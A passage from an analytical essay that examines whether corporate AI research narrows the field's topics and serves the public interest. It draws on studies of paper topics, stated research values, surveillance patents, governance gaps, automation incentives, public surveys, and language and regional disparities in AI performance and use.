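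The finding could also come partly from the adjustment for size. The regression assumes that variety rises by the same amount every time an organisation doubles its number of papers. But an organisation that already covers most topics has few left to add. If variety levels off, the regression will predict too much variety for the largest organisations, including these six, and make them look narrow.

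Even if firms study a narrower range of topics, they wrote too few of the papers to narrow the field much directly. The 15 most active companies contributed to about a quarter of AI papers from 2015 to 2019 and about a fifth in early 2020. They could have a larger effect by influencing what other researchers study. Klinger and colleagues estimate that papers with a company author got about 2.5 times as many citations as comparable papers without one. Adjusting for topic lowers this to about 2.1 times, so the popularity of the firms' topics explains only a small part of their advantage.

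Newer work supports the finding that academic research is more varied. *Towards Industrial Convergence* covers about 9,000 papers published with their code in four areas, including computer vision and language processing. In samples of equal size, papers by academics covered more topics than company papers in every area, so the difference isn't only due to firms preferring certain areas. Papers with at least one industry author also combined topics in more conventional ways.

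The companies covered a narrower range of topics than the academics, but their projects used more programming languages and spread the work over them more evenly. Among academic projects, 41 percent used only Python. One plausible reason is that companies build software for others to use, while academics often write code only to support a paper.

### The values stated in influential papers

Topic models can show what researchers study but not why they think it is worth studying. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) looked for those reasons in 100 highly cited papers published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine learning conference. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and noted every quality that a sentence presented as desirable.

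Birhane and colleagues found 59 values in the papers they studied. The most common were performance, in 96 percent of papers, and generalisation, meaning that a method works on new data or tasks, in 89 percent. No paper mentioned justice or autonomy. Sixty-eight percent did not mention any societal need, and another 17 percent mentioned one without explaining how the work would meet it. The remaining 15 percent gave some justification, which the researchers judged rigorous in 4 percent of all papers. One paper discussed the harm its work might do, and another mentioned that harm was possible.

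The analysis is most useful where it examines what authors mean by a value such as efficiency. Authors valued efficiency in 84 percent of the papers, but they usually meant that a method could handle larger models or more data with the same equipment, not that it would help researchers with little money. None of the papers presented evidence that efficiency would help communities with few resources.

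The exact percentages depend on how one classifies the sentences. Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), contains an earlier version of the analysis with 67 values, in which performance appeared in 87 percent of papers instead of 96. Merging similar values could explain both changes, since a combined category appears in more papers. The overall picture is the same in both versions. Two readers of the same paper agreed only moderately on which values it contained, but more closely on whether it discussed harm or the needs of society.

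Between 2008–09 and 2018–19, the share of these papers with a Big Tech author rose from 13 to 47 percent. Counting papers with Big Tech funding as well raises the later figure to 66 percent (58 percent in the thesis). Birhane and colleagues consider the firms' growing presence consistent with values that concentrate power in the hands of those who already have it. However, they don't compare papers by firms with papers by universities, and 81 percent of the later papers had ties to a university. University researchers who never took company money may well write the same way, because they are trying to satisfy the same reviewers.

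It is also unclear how unusual these values are. Chemists and engineers presumably say that their methods work well and are new. An author who leaves out the social benefits of a better algorithm may have thought them obvious, or had no space. The papers predate a NeurIPS requirement that authors discuss the broader impact of their work, so later papers should mention harm more often.

A comparison between firms and universities would now be fairly easy. Birhane and colleagues have published all their annotations, and *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) adapts their approach to ten broad values, including fairness and societal implications, that software can look for in large numbers of abstracts. Birhane and colleagues warn that automatic methods miss values expressed in subtle ways, but the comparison would still be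 informative if the software missed them equally often in papers from firms and from universities.

### Computer vision and surveillance

Some of the same researchers examined whether a few companies are responsible for research that ends up in surveillance. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) linked more than 19,000 papers published from 1990 to 2020 at CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Computer vision is the part of AI that interprets pictures and video.

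The team read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. According to Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the version published in Nature, 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extracted data about people. This includes data about places where people live and work, such as homes, offices and roads. In the preprint, 68 percent of the papers and patents dealt specifically with human bodies or body parts.

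For the full collection, the team searched the patents for words that indicate surveillance. Among papers cited in any patent, the share cited in at least one surveillance patent rose from 50 percent in the 1990s to 79 percent in the 2010s. Patents also cited far more papers by then, so the number of papers linked to surveillance grew more than fivefold, from roughly 330 to 1,840.

Large technology companies and elite universities were both among the leading sources of these papers. At 74 percent of institutions with at least ten papers cited in patents, most of those papers were linked to surveillance. Kalluri and colleagues therefore describe a norm across the whole field rather than the work of a few rogue organisations. This is evidence against a simple version of the profit route, in which only firms do the objectionable research. Profit may still matter later, when someone turns a university's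 paper into a product.

The count of surveillance links is generous, because patents often list many possible uses and one patent is enough to link a paper to surveillance. If each patent had a 20 percent chance of containing a surveillance word, a paper cited in five patents would have a 67 percent chance of being linked. The share of linked papers could therefore rise just because patents cite each paper more often. A linked paper can also have other uses. For example, a method for detecting pedestrians can keep a car from hitting them. However, CSET's *Surveillance in the CV Literature* points out that the research literature leaves out classified work and unpublished industry research, which might include some of the most intrusive systems.

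### Safety research and problems in use

Responsible AI research, which studies AI's ethical, social and legal effects, is a more direct test of whether firms avoid inconvenient subjects. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) compared firms' work in this area with mainstream AI research and concluded that the firms' work is limited in both amount and range.

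*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers newer work on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It compares papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with papers by six leading American universities. Under fractional counting, the companies had 1,527 papers and the universities had 3,578.

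The companies devoted 16 percent of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent for the universities. But the companies concentrated on work done mainly before release, such as testing models and training them to behave as intended. Universities had far more influence in research on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for risks that matter once people use a system. They found such risks in 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers, and concluded that firms "severely neglect" them.

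Converting their counts into rates shows that the neglect is uneven.

| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Accuracy and made-up facts | 16 | 8 |
| Disclosure and audits | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

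Firms wrote much less than universities about medicine and misinformation, and twice as much about accuracy, which customers notice and will pay for. This fits the explanation that profit shapes what firms study. But firms and universities wrote about equally little on persuasion and flattery, the topics one would expect firms to have the strongest reason to avoid. None of those papers covered the risk that users become addicted to a chatbot or form a relationship with it. Since both groups neglect these topics, the firms' need for profit can't be the only cause.

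These rates are based on few papers, and the search terms were narrow. For example, a paper counted as medical if it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, but not if it mentioned only patients. The true rates are probably higher for both groups.

Lack of data may explain much of what universities leave out. Companies have records of what people ask their systems and what goes wrong, while outsiders must rely on press reports, old collections of conversations and their own tests. Strauss and colleagues also blame a philosophy concerned with existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. They argue that this philosophy leads researchers to treat the model itself as the danger and give less attention to how companies sell and use it. This explanation fits neither route neatly, because researchers' beliefs need not follow from their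 backgrounds or from the firm's revenue.

### Whether deep learning won on its merits

Defenders of the field can reply that researchers converged on deep learning because it works. This reply is considerably stronger now than when Klinger and colleagues listed poor performance outside the training data among deep learning's main weaknesses. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts show how much the method has improved since then. If many more researchers had stayed with older methods for the sake of variety, much of their effort would probably have been wasted.

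Some of the variety in university research may also reflect a lack of money. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that academics might keep using an old method because they lack the equipment or skills for a better one. That could be why the lower-ranked universities in Ahmed and Wahed's study wrote more about older methods. Giving these universities more computing power might help their researchers but make the field less varied.

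Hardly anyone has funded the alternatives to deep learning on a similar scale, so its success doesn't prove that they would have failed with the same investment. Deep learning was itself unfashionable for decades. If everyone in the 1980s had committed to expert systems (programs that apply rules written by human specialists), there might have been nobody left to develop it.

Some of the best results also combine deep learning with older ideas. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a traditional search method alongside its neural networks. The Lean code that came with many of OpenAI's manuscripts relies on formal logic. Such symbolic methods made up a shrinking share of the papers that Klinger and colleagues studied. On balance, the results of 2026 make the convergence on one method look much less harmful than it did in 2022, but they are also a reason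 to continue some work on other methods.

### Narrow methods and narrow purposes

The success of deep learning answers only the complaint about methods. The range of methods a field uses doesn't determine the range of purposes it serves, since it could use one method for everything from advertising to crop disease, or a dozen methods for advertising alone. Topic models mix the two, because they count both methods, such as "recurrent neural networks", and purposes, such as "patients", as topics.

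Suppose a field has four topics with equal shares: health, advertising, logic and neural networks. Its balance, 1 − HHI, is 0.75. This score falls to 0.625 if all the logic researchers switch to neural networks, and also if all the health researchers switch to advertising. The first change might be progress, but the second deprives patients of all the field's health research. Whether a fall in thematic diversity is bad therefore depends on which topics shrank.

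The useful evidence about the purposes of research comes from comparing particular subjects. Klinger and colleagues found that companies did relatively less research on health, law and ethics, and Strauss and colleagues later found a similar gap in medicine using different data and methods. Of the findings in these studies, this gap best supports the idea that profit shapes what firms study, although differences in access to patients could explain part of it. The gap does not necessarily harm the public, because universities may be filling it.

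Counting papers by topic can underestimate how many purposes a firm's research serves, because a better general-purpose language model may help doctors even if nobody at the firm has written a paper about health. But someone still has to find out whether the model gives safe advice in a real hospital. Strauss and colleagues found only about 62 papers on medical settings among roughly 5,100 from the companies and universities together.

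### Ways to widen research

Governments could support less popular methods directly, but Klinger and colleagues see three obstacles. Officials want quick economic results as much as firms do. They also find it hard to tell a neglected good idea from a bad one, especially when those who know most about it are asking for money. Public research budgets are also small next to those of the large firms. Klinger and colleagues suggest that regulation could help by penalising algorithmic failures, environmental harm and heavy use of personal data, which would give firms reasons to look for alternatives.

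Widening the purposes of research should be easier than widening its methods. A government can fund work on a disease or an overlooked language without predicting which method will work best, and let researchers use whatever works, including deep learning.

To study problems that appear after release, outsiders mainly need data. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give them access to records of how people use high-risk systems, while protecting users' privacy. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Firms would need some legal protection. Otherwise the records could be used against them in court, and a company that found its chatbot was harming users would have a strong reason not to investigate further.

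## What the public interest in AI research is and who can speak for it

Strauss and colleagues found that leading AI companies devote a smaller share of their papers to medical settings than universities do. Whether that share is too small depends on how large it should be. Premise 4, that firms' choice of problems departs from the public interest, therefore needs a standard for the public interest, but critics of the firms seldom state theirs.

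### Four standards that can disagree

The market standard judges research by what people buy or use. If people pay for a product or spend hours on it, they presumably wanted the research behind it. The survey standard judges research by what people say they want. Both standards take people's wishes as they are, even when they rest on mistakes.

The deliberative standard defines the public interest as what people would choose if they knew more and listened to one another. In *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science* (2013), the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this ideal "well-ordered science". Research is well ordered if it pursues the questions that representatives of every point of view would choose together once experts had corrected their factual errors and each was trying to help the others succeed.

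Under the need standard, research should go to the problems that do the most harm, whoever suffers from them. Kitcher's version for medicine, the Fair Share Principle, divides resources among equally tractable diseases in proportion to the burden each causes. Kitcher expects informed deliberators to agree on this principle. But they might also set money aside for questions that merely fascinate people, which a strict need standard wouldn't allow.

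Suppose a laboratory can develop one of two systems for a telephone line on which nurses give medical advice. One would answer the calls itself and replace the nurses, while the other would listen in and suggest questions for the nurse to ask. The facts in the table are invented.

| Standard | System it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Replacement | It saves a hospital $5 million a year, and the assistant saves $2 million |
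| Survey | Assistant | 70 percent of callers say they want to talk to a nurse |
| Deliberative | Replacement at night, assistant by day | Participants learn that a quarter of night calls go unanswered |
| Need | Replacement | The people in the worst health live where there are no nurses to assist |

A critic who says the laboratory ignores the public by building the replacement would be right by the survey standard but wrong by the need standard. Different facts would change these results, but the standards might still disagree.

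### What consumers gain

Most people pay nothing for AI chatbots, so sales are a poor measure of what chatbots are worth to them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, instead asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for money. Each of the 1,908 respondents in March 2026 received one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each amount, the team calculated an average value of $124.50 a month. Across 115 million users, that comes to about $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the benefit people get beyond what they pay.

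Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates that the total value users place on generative AI tools rose from $116 billion in July 2025 to $183 billion in July 2026. The growth since March came from new users, since the value each user placed on the tools had fallen slightly.

The median user wanted about $11 a month, but the average was $124.50 because 12 percent refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, those users account for $60 of the average (0.12 × $500). The market standard therefore gives a small group of enthusiasts nearly as much weight as all other users together.

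The offers were hypothetical, and people who answer online surveys may be unusually keen on technology. But even half the estimate would far exceed the team's figure of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer revenue from these tools in 2025. Consumers appear to keep most of the benefit, though the revenue figure leaves out sales to businesses.

This is good evidence against anyone who thinks corporate AI research does nothing for the public. It is much weaker evidence about premise 4, because the survey compares having today's chatbots with having none. If different research would have led to tools worth $300 billion, the actual research was misdirected even though users gain $172 billion from it. The estimate also ignores people who don't use chatbots, and side effects such as addiction and lost expertise. (It ignores any speeding up of science too, which would count in the firms' favour.)

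### How markets can misdirect innovation

Brynjolfsson (2022), one of the economists behind the estimate, had warned four years earlier in *The Turing Trap* that markets reward too much automation, in which machines replace workers, relative to augmentation, in which machines enable workers to do new things. Both can raise productivity. But employers still need the workers whose abilities a machine extends, so those workers can bargain for a share of the gains, while workers whom a machine replaces lose income and political influence.

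Economists have a standard theorem that, under certain conditions, a market reaches an outcome in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Brynjolfsson points out that the theorem doesn't hold when inventions change what the economy can produce, or when a transaction affects people outside it. For example, an employer that replaces 100 workers with software counts the wages it saves but has no reason to count the harm to the workers' families and neighbours, or to the shops where the workers spent their pay.

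*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) expresses part of this argument in a formula. The benefit of a service, leaving labour costs aside, is

a = b + u

where b is the provider's part and u is what the buyer gains beyond the price. Suppose that b is $10 and u is $8 when a person does the work, while b is $9 and u is $3 when software does it. Employing the person costs an extra $4. The provider would get only $1 for that $4, so it automates. But provider and buyer together would have gained $6 from the person's work, so automation has cost them $2 overall. The model adds a further loss, because people without wages buy fewer services from everyone else.

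The result assumes that buyers get at least as much from the human service and that the provider cannot charge them for the whole difference. If software serves buyers better, as it increasingly may, much of the case for keeping the person disappears. The model also counts money paid to a distant AI supplier as a loss, because it measures the welfare of a local economy. A town and the world could therefore have different interests in the same software.

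Acemoglu (2021), in *Harms of AI*, argues that AI's costs come from how people now develop and use it, "to empower corporations and governments against workers and citizens", and not from the technology itself. He acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence that these costs are imminent or substantial, but thinks governments might need to redirect AI research because competition alone might not be enough. If Acemoglu is right, splitting up the large firms would do little to reduce these costs, because smaller companies would have the same reason to sell labour-saving software.

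History gives some reason to doubt that markets always favour automation. Brynjolfsson himself says that augmentation mattered far more for most of the past two centuries, even though employers wanted to save on wages then too, and that median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820. He warns that newer technologies may work differently, and *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025) uses trends in patents to argue that automation still dominates the design of workplace AI. Patents can show that firms emphasise automation, but we can't call that emphasis excessive without some idea of how much automation would be best.

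Defenders of the firms can reply that a company with more than a billion users has strong reasons to learn what people want and the money to find out. Anthropic built an AI interviewer and tested it on 1,250 professionals. The company then interviewed tens of thousands of its users in 159 countries and 70 languages for *What 81,000 people want from AI*. According to Anthropic (2026), it launched a regular survey in April 2026 that asks, among other things, what people would ideally want from AI.

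This reply is convincing for products that people choose for themselves, since a chatbot that annoys its users will lose them. It is less convincing for automation at work, where the employer is the customer and the worker the software replaces has no say in the purchase. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) compared the traits that workers want in AI systems with those that developers intend to build. One of the largest mismatches was that workers wanted straightforward systems while developers aimed for polite ones. A firm that learned this could profit from fixing it, but learning that workers want to keep their jobs gives it no such reason to stop selling software that replaces them.

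### What people say AI should do

Many polls measure how people feel about AI. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 9 percent were more excited. Other pollsters ask whether AI is developing too fast. Neither question helps anyone choose research topics, because a worried person might want less AI research or much more of it on safety.

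Questions about particular uses are more informative. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 American adults, 73 percent opposed AI tools recommending how people should vote, and 8 percent supported it. Respondents also opposed AI tools giving definitive diagnoses or treatment plans, by 59 to 18 percent, and even general medical information, by 54 to 27 percent. Slightly more supported AI tools giving investment advice (39 percent) than opposed it (34 percent).

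The answers about medicine complicate the critics' best example. Firms write relatively little about medical settings, but if surveys are the standard, that may be roughly what the public wants. People might also oppose medical uses because they doubt that anyone has shown them to be safe, in which case more research would help. The poll can't distinguish these explanations, and opinions may change as people get used to the tools. The project behind Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* could track such changes, because it has surveyed Americans three times since October 2024 on where AI should and shouldn't be used.

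Surveys about research itself tend to be general. A survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Americans want safety, transparency and accountability to guide AI research. Hardly anyone opposes these principles, and they don't help a funder choose between a project on radiology and one on crop disease. In a poll by Research!America (2026), a group that campaigns for research funding, 68 percent wanted Congress to spend more on science and technology. Research!America asked about science as a whole and did not ask what people would give up to pay for it.

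AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) asked Americans to name, in their own words, up to five issues for the government to work on, which avoids suggesting answers to them. They named personal finances, health care, immigration and how well Washington functions, among other issues. Health care translates easily into research topics, but it is hard to say what share of AI papers should concern immigration.

### Measuring a mismatch

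A better survey would ask people to divide 100 points among the purposes of AI research. Researchers could then sort published papers by purpose and compare each purpose's share of the papers with its share of the points. The table shows this comparison with invented numbers.

| Purpose | Public's points | Firms' papers (%) | Universities' papers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 35 | 15 | 25 |
| Safety and misuse | 25 | 15 | 15 |
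| Education | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Office work and programming | 15 | 45 | 40 |
| Shopping and entertainment | 10 | 20 | 10 |

If pᵢ is the public's share for a purpose and rᵢ is the research share, the mismatch is

M = ½ × (|p₁ − r₁| + |p₂ − r₂| + … + |pₙ − rₙ|)

M is the percentage of papers that would have to change purpose for the research to match the public's wishes. In this invented case, M is 40 for the firms and 25 for the universities. The critics would be right that the firms' research is further from what the public wants, but a quarter of the universities' papers would also have to change purpose.

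The same formula works with the other standards. Replacing the public's points with shares of disease burden, for example, would compare medical research with need. But M treats every paper as equally useful, and some problems need less research than others because they are easier or more research wouldn't help. Like any count by topic, M also misses the purposes a general-purpose model serves.

In a similar comparison for disease, Kitcher reports that research on many conditions that affect the world's poor gets a hundredth of its fair share or less.

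*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations how much they wanted AI to take over tasks in their jobs, after prompting them to think about job loss and enjoyment. Workers were positive about 46 percent of the 844 tasks, most often because automation would free time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, they were positive about only 17 percent. Wanting AI to take over a task does not mean wanting it to take over the whole job. Workers generally preferred more human involvement than AI experts considered necessary.

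The experts also rated how well AI could already do each task. Shao and colleagues then used a language model to match the tasks with start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator and with research papers on AI agents, which are systems that carry out work on their own. They report that 41 percent of the matches between start-ups and tasks involved tasks that workers had little desire to see automated, and they call this a critical mismatch.

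That conclusion seems too strong. If the dividing line is the same one that put 46 percent of tasks on the positive side, workers did not particularly want to automate the other 54 percent. Start-ups choosing tasks at random would then have landed on those about 54 percent of the time, more than the observed 41 percent. Shao and colleagues themselves found no significant difference between the groups in the number of start-ups per task. The start-ups appear roughly indifferent to workers' wishes rather than opposed to them, which is a milder criticism.

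Research papers did somewhat better, since they clustered on tasks that workers wanted to automate and that AI could not yet do well. But the three tasks with the most papers, over 1,100 each, were all done by computer scientists and programmers. Researchers may have been solving the problems they knew best, which would be consistent with the staffing route.

The study also shows that the market and survey standards gave different results in practice. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 percent of use of Anthropic's Claude chatbot in the winter of 2024–25. Some of those occupations may employ few people, so the gap could be smaller than it appears. For premise 4, the main limitation is that Shao and colleagues did not separate papers by large firms from papers by universities. They also asked workers about their own jobs, which are only part of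 what the public might want AI research to address.

### Whether universities and governments represent the public better

Proposals to move AI research out of firms assume that whoever does it instead will serve the public better. Brookings, for example, writes that academic institutions "often prioritize public interest and advancement of knowledge" over profit. It gives no evidence for this. The two aims can also conflict, because a result can advance knowledge without interesting anyone outside the field.

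Professors have to please reviewers instead of customers, and they need projects that a student can finish. Brynjolfsson suggests that this draws them to automation too. Copying a human ability is a convenient assignment because people have already shown that the task is possible and useful. Elite universities are also poor substitutes for firms if the public interest requires researchers who resemble the public, because many of their students come from wealthy families.

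Universities aren't fully separate from firms or the military either. The MIT project behind the Brookings article lists Accenture, Microsoft and IBM among its funders, along with the National Science Foundation and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which does research for the US military. The US Navy's research office helped pay for the study by Shao and colleagues, which has no obvious military purpose, so military money doesn't always determine the topic. Military money might determine it more often in work on drones or image recognition. When Gnewuch and Ruas counted papers with public or non-profit funding, they did not separate defence ministries from health agencies, but their data include the funders' names, so someone could do so.

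Governments have a better claim to represent the public, since voters can remove them. But the disease research budgets that Kitcher criticises came from elected governments, which funded research on their own citizens' complaints while neglecting diseases that kill poor children elsewhere. Kitcher blames policymakers who serve powerful constituencies and scientists who pursue whatever fascinates them, not the profit motive. Brynjolfsson notes that the American tax code taxes labour much more heavily than equipment, which encourages employers to automate.

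Only 15 percent of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, according to a survey that Anthropic itself published. But people may distrust companies without thinking that professors or officials would choose better.

The best argument for universities is their independence. A professor with tenure can spend ten years on a question that no customer will pay for, or study the harm that a company's product does without the company's permission. Hundreds of universities will also make different mistakes, whereas a few firms with similar customers may all overlook the same thing. These are good reasons to fund academic research even if professors are no more representative of the public than engineers at Google.

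### Citizens' assemblies and public input

If neither firms nor professors can speak for the public, one could ask the public to deliberate. *Science's Social Responsibility*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the procedure that Kitcher first imagined. People with different preferences learn the relevant facts and revise their wishes out of respect for one another. Impartial experts estimate how likely research is to deliver each result, an arbitrator draws up possible agendas, and the participants vote. On this view, science is well ordered if its agenda matches the one this procedure would have produced, even if nobody carries it out.

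Kitcher would include the views of people from countries too poor to fund research, and even the likely views of future generations. A national vote would therefore fall well short of his ideal. So would an opinion poll, which he would regard as a vulgar form of democracy because it gives weight to uninformed opinions.

Larroulet Philippi (2018), in *Well-Ordered Science*, objects that nobody can know what the imagined discussion would conclude, so it can't serve as a benchmark. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, questions whether Kitcher's arguments justify the ideal. Larroulet Philippi's objection is especially damaging in a dispute about premise 4. If a critic claims that informed citizens would choose research on neglected languages and a firm claims that they would choose better coding tools, neither can prove the other wrong.

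Real assemblies could reduce this uncertainty. Kitcher suggests bringing together a representative group and teaching its members about human needs and the prospects of current research. Organisers could give the same question and information to three separate groups. If all three chose similar research agendas, that would be some evidence that informed people want those things. If they chose very different ones, there might be no definite public interest in this sense.

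The design of an assembly affects its answer. *Epistemic Standards for Participatory Technology Assessment* (Durán and Pirtle, 2020) points out that organisers must decide how much background information to provide and how long people should deliberate. Whoever provides the information has considerable influence, and in AI the best-informed experts often work for the firms. A small assembly can also exclude minorities by chance. If 100 people are drawn at random, there is a 13 percent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that none of them belongs to a group that makes up 2 percent of the population. Organisers can reserve places for the groups they think of, but others may still be left out.

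AI developers have tried a simpler form of public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a language model. About half of the ideas in the resulting list overlapped with the list Anthropic already used. A small model trained on the public's list did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's list, and it showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes.

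That experiment showed a firm can build public input into a model without making it noticeably worse. But the participants voted online without first studying the subject together, so the result is closer to a survey than to Kitcher's ideal. They also voted only on how a model should behave, not on what the company should research. Interviews with 81,000 users have the same limitation, and they leave out people who have never used the product, including anyone whose problems it doesn't yet address.

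Governments could go further with resources they already control. The National Science Foundation, for example, could let a citizens' assembly allocate a tenth of the computing time it provides to academics, and leave the rest to expert reviewers. Comparing the two sets of projects after a few years would show whether informed citizens choose different research from the reviewers, and whether their projects succeed as often.

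## Which populations gain from corporate AI research

Even if everyone agreed on what AI research should achieve, its results could reach some people long before others. Figures on language, country and health readily support premise 5, that some populations gain much less than others. It is harder to show that the firms' choice of research problems causes this gap, because people also gain less from a new technology if they have no electricity, can't afford it or live where nobody offers it.

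### Speakers and money

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, compared language technology with how many people speak each language and how large their economies are. For a task such as translation, they gave each language a score u from 0 to 1, dividing the performance of published systems by the best possible performance. They then took a weighted average over all languages:

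M = Σ dₗ × uₗ, where dₗ = nₗ^τ / Σ nₗ^τ

Here nₗ is the number of people who speak language l. Setting τ to 1 counts every speaker equally, and setting it to 0 counts every language equally. If three languages have 90 million, 9 million and 1 million speakers and scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, M is 0.77 when speakers count equally and 0.47 when languages do. In the real data, translation from English scored about 0.25 by speakers and 0.005 by languages, because published results covered only 101 of the world's roughly 6,500 languages.

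Blasi and colleagues also counted how many papers in a large archive of language-processing research mentioned each language. They assigned each language a share of national GDP in proportion to its speakers, so Nahuatl, which 1.3 percent of Mexicans speak, got 1.3 percent of Mexico's GDP. A language's GDP predicted its number of papers considerably better than its number of speakers did. By their estimate, 233 million Bengali speakers and 30 million German speakers knew no English. They found two studies of translation from Bengali into English and none from English into Bengali, compared with 25 from German into English and 33 from English into German.

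The number of speakers may still matter despite this result, because a language's GDP is calculated here as its number of speakers multiplied by average income in their country. The comparison shows that income helps to predict research even after accounting for the number of speakers. But most of the papers came from universities, where scientists gained no extra citations by covering more languages. The study is therefore good evidence that language research favoured rich populations, but it only weakly supports the claim that companies were the reason.

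### Languages in current models

In 2021 researchers usually built a separate system for each task and often for each language. One large model now handles dozens of languages, including some that its developers never specifically worked on. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local school, university and professional exams. Each question was asked in its original language and in an English translation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

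| Model | Original language | English translation | Local knowledge, original language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 79.7 | 71.2 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 77.5 | 71.3 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 74.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 4-31B (Google, open-weight) | 67.3 | 64.7 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B (Meta, open-weight) | 54.5 | 59.2 | 45.3 |
| Apertus-70B (Swiss public institutions, open-weight) | 38.5 | 43.9 | 32.2 |

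The three leading closed models did better in the original language than in English, so it is no longer true that the best AI works properly only in English. However, GPT-5.5 translated the questions, and its mistakes may have lowered the English scores. All six models did worse on local knowledge than on the questions as a whole. "Local knowledge" means facts recorded mainly in local sources, such as the names of traditional instruments.

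For 13.6 percent of the questions about particular regions, the models as a group did no better than chance in either language. Among countries with many questions, this share was highest for Ghana and Nigeria. Most of the models were small open ones, so the best models may do better on some of these questions.

The amount of text on the web in each language explains much of the difference in how well models handle them. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. Translation quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages often used for training. English makes up 41 percent of Common Crawl and Fijian about 0.0001 percent. Models do much worse in languages with little text, but the gap has been shrinking with successive models.

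AI firms did not choose which languages are short of text, but they can pay people to write or record more, and they decide which languages get extra training and testing. Burkert and colleagues judge that every major laboratory gives this attention to Korean but not to Indonesian, although Indonesian has more text in Common Crawl and 200 million speakers to Korean's 80 million. South Korea is much richer than Indonesia, so this difference is to be expected if revenue guides the choice. Arabic has less text than either language but gets the same attention as Korean, and it has 370 million speakers, some in very rich countries.

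The performance gap between English and other languages is larger for AI agents than for chatbots. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues at Meta translated an English test of agents into ten languages. All seven agents scored lower outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points, and larger models in the same family did not have a smaller gap. The team attributed 55 percent of the gap to the agents themselves and most of the rest to faulty translation. If that share held for every agent, the true gaps would be about 5 to 10 points. The ten languages included Chinese and Japanese, so this disadvantage isn't confined to poor countries.

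African languages remain furthest behind on average, but model performance varies widely among them. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that Gemini 2.0, now an old model, sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Models did much worse in Wolof.

### Use of AI by country

Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use generative AI, based on data from its own software, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. The 2025 figures come from its *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), and those for the first quarter of 2026 from its *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). The latest figures come from IT之家's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news story on Microsoft's next report.

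| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes a widening divide and wrote that AI adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South in late 2025. That is correct in percentage points (1.8 against 1.0), but relative to its starting level, adoption grew by about 8 percent in both, and the ratio between them has hardly changed since. The South isn't catching up, but it is falling behind only in percentage points, because the same ratio produces a larger gap as both rates rise.

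The Southern figure may also be too low. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), which describes the method, reports limited data for Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China. The averages imply that the South has about four-fifths of the world's working-age people, so it must include China, which would make up roughly a quarter of the group. If Microsoft's estimate for China were 10 percentage points too low, the Southern average would be about 2.5 points too low.

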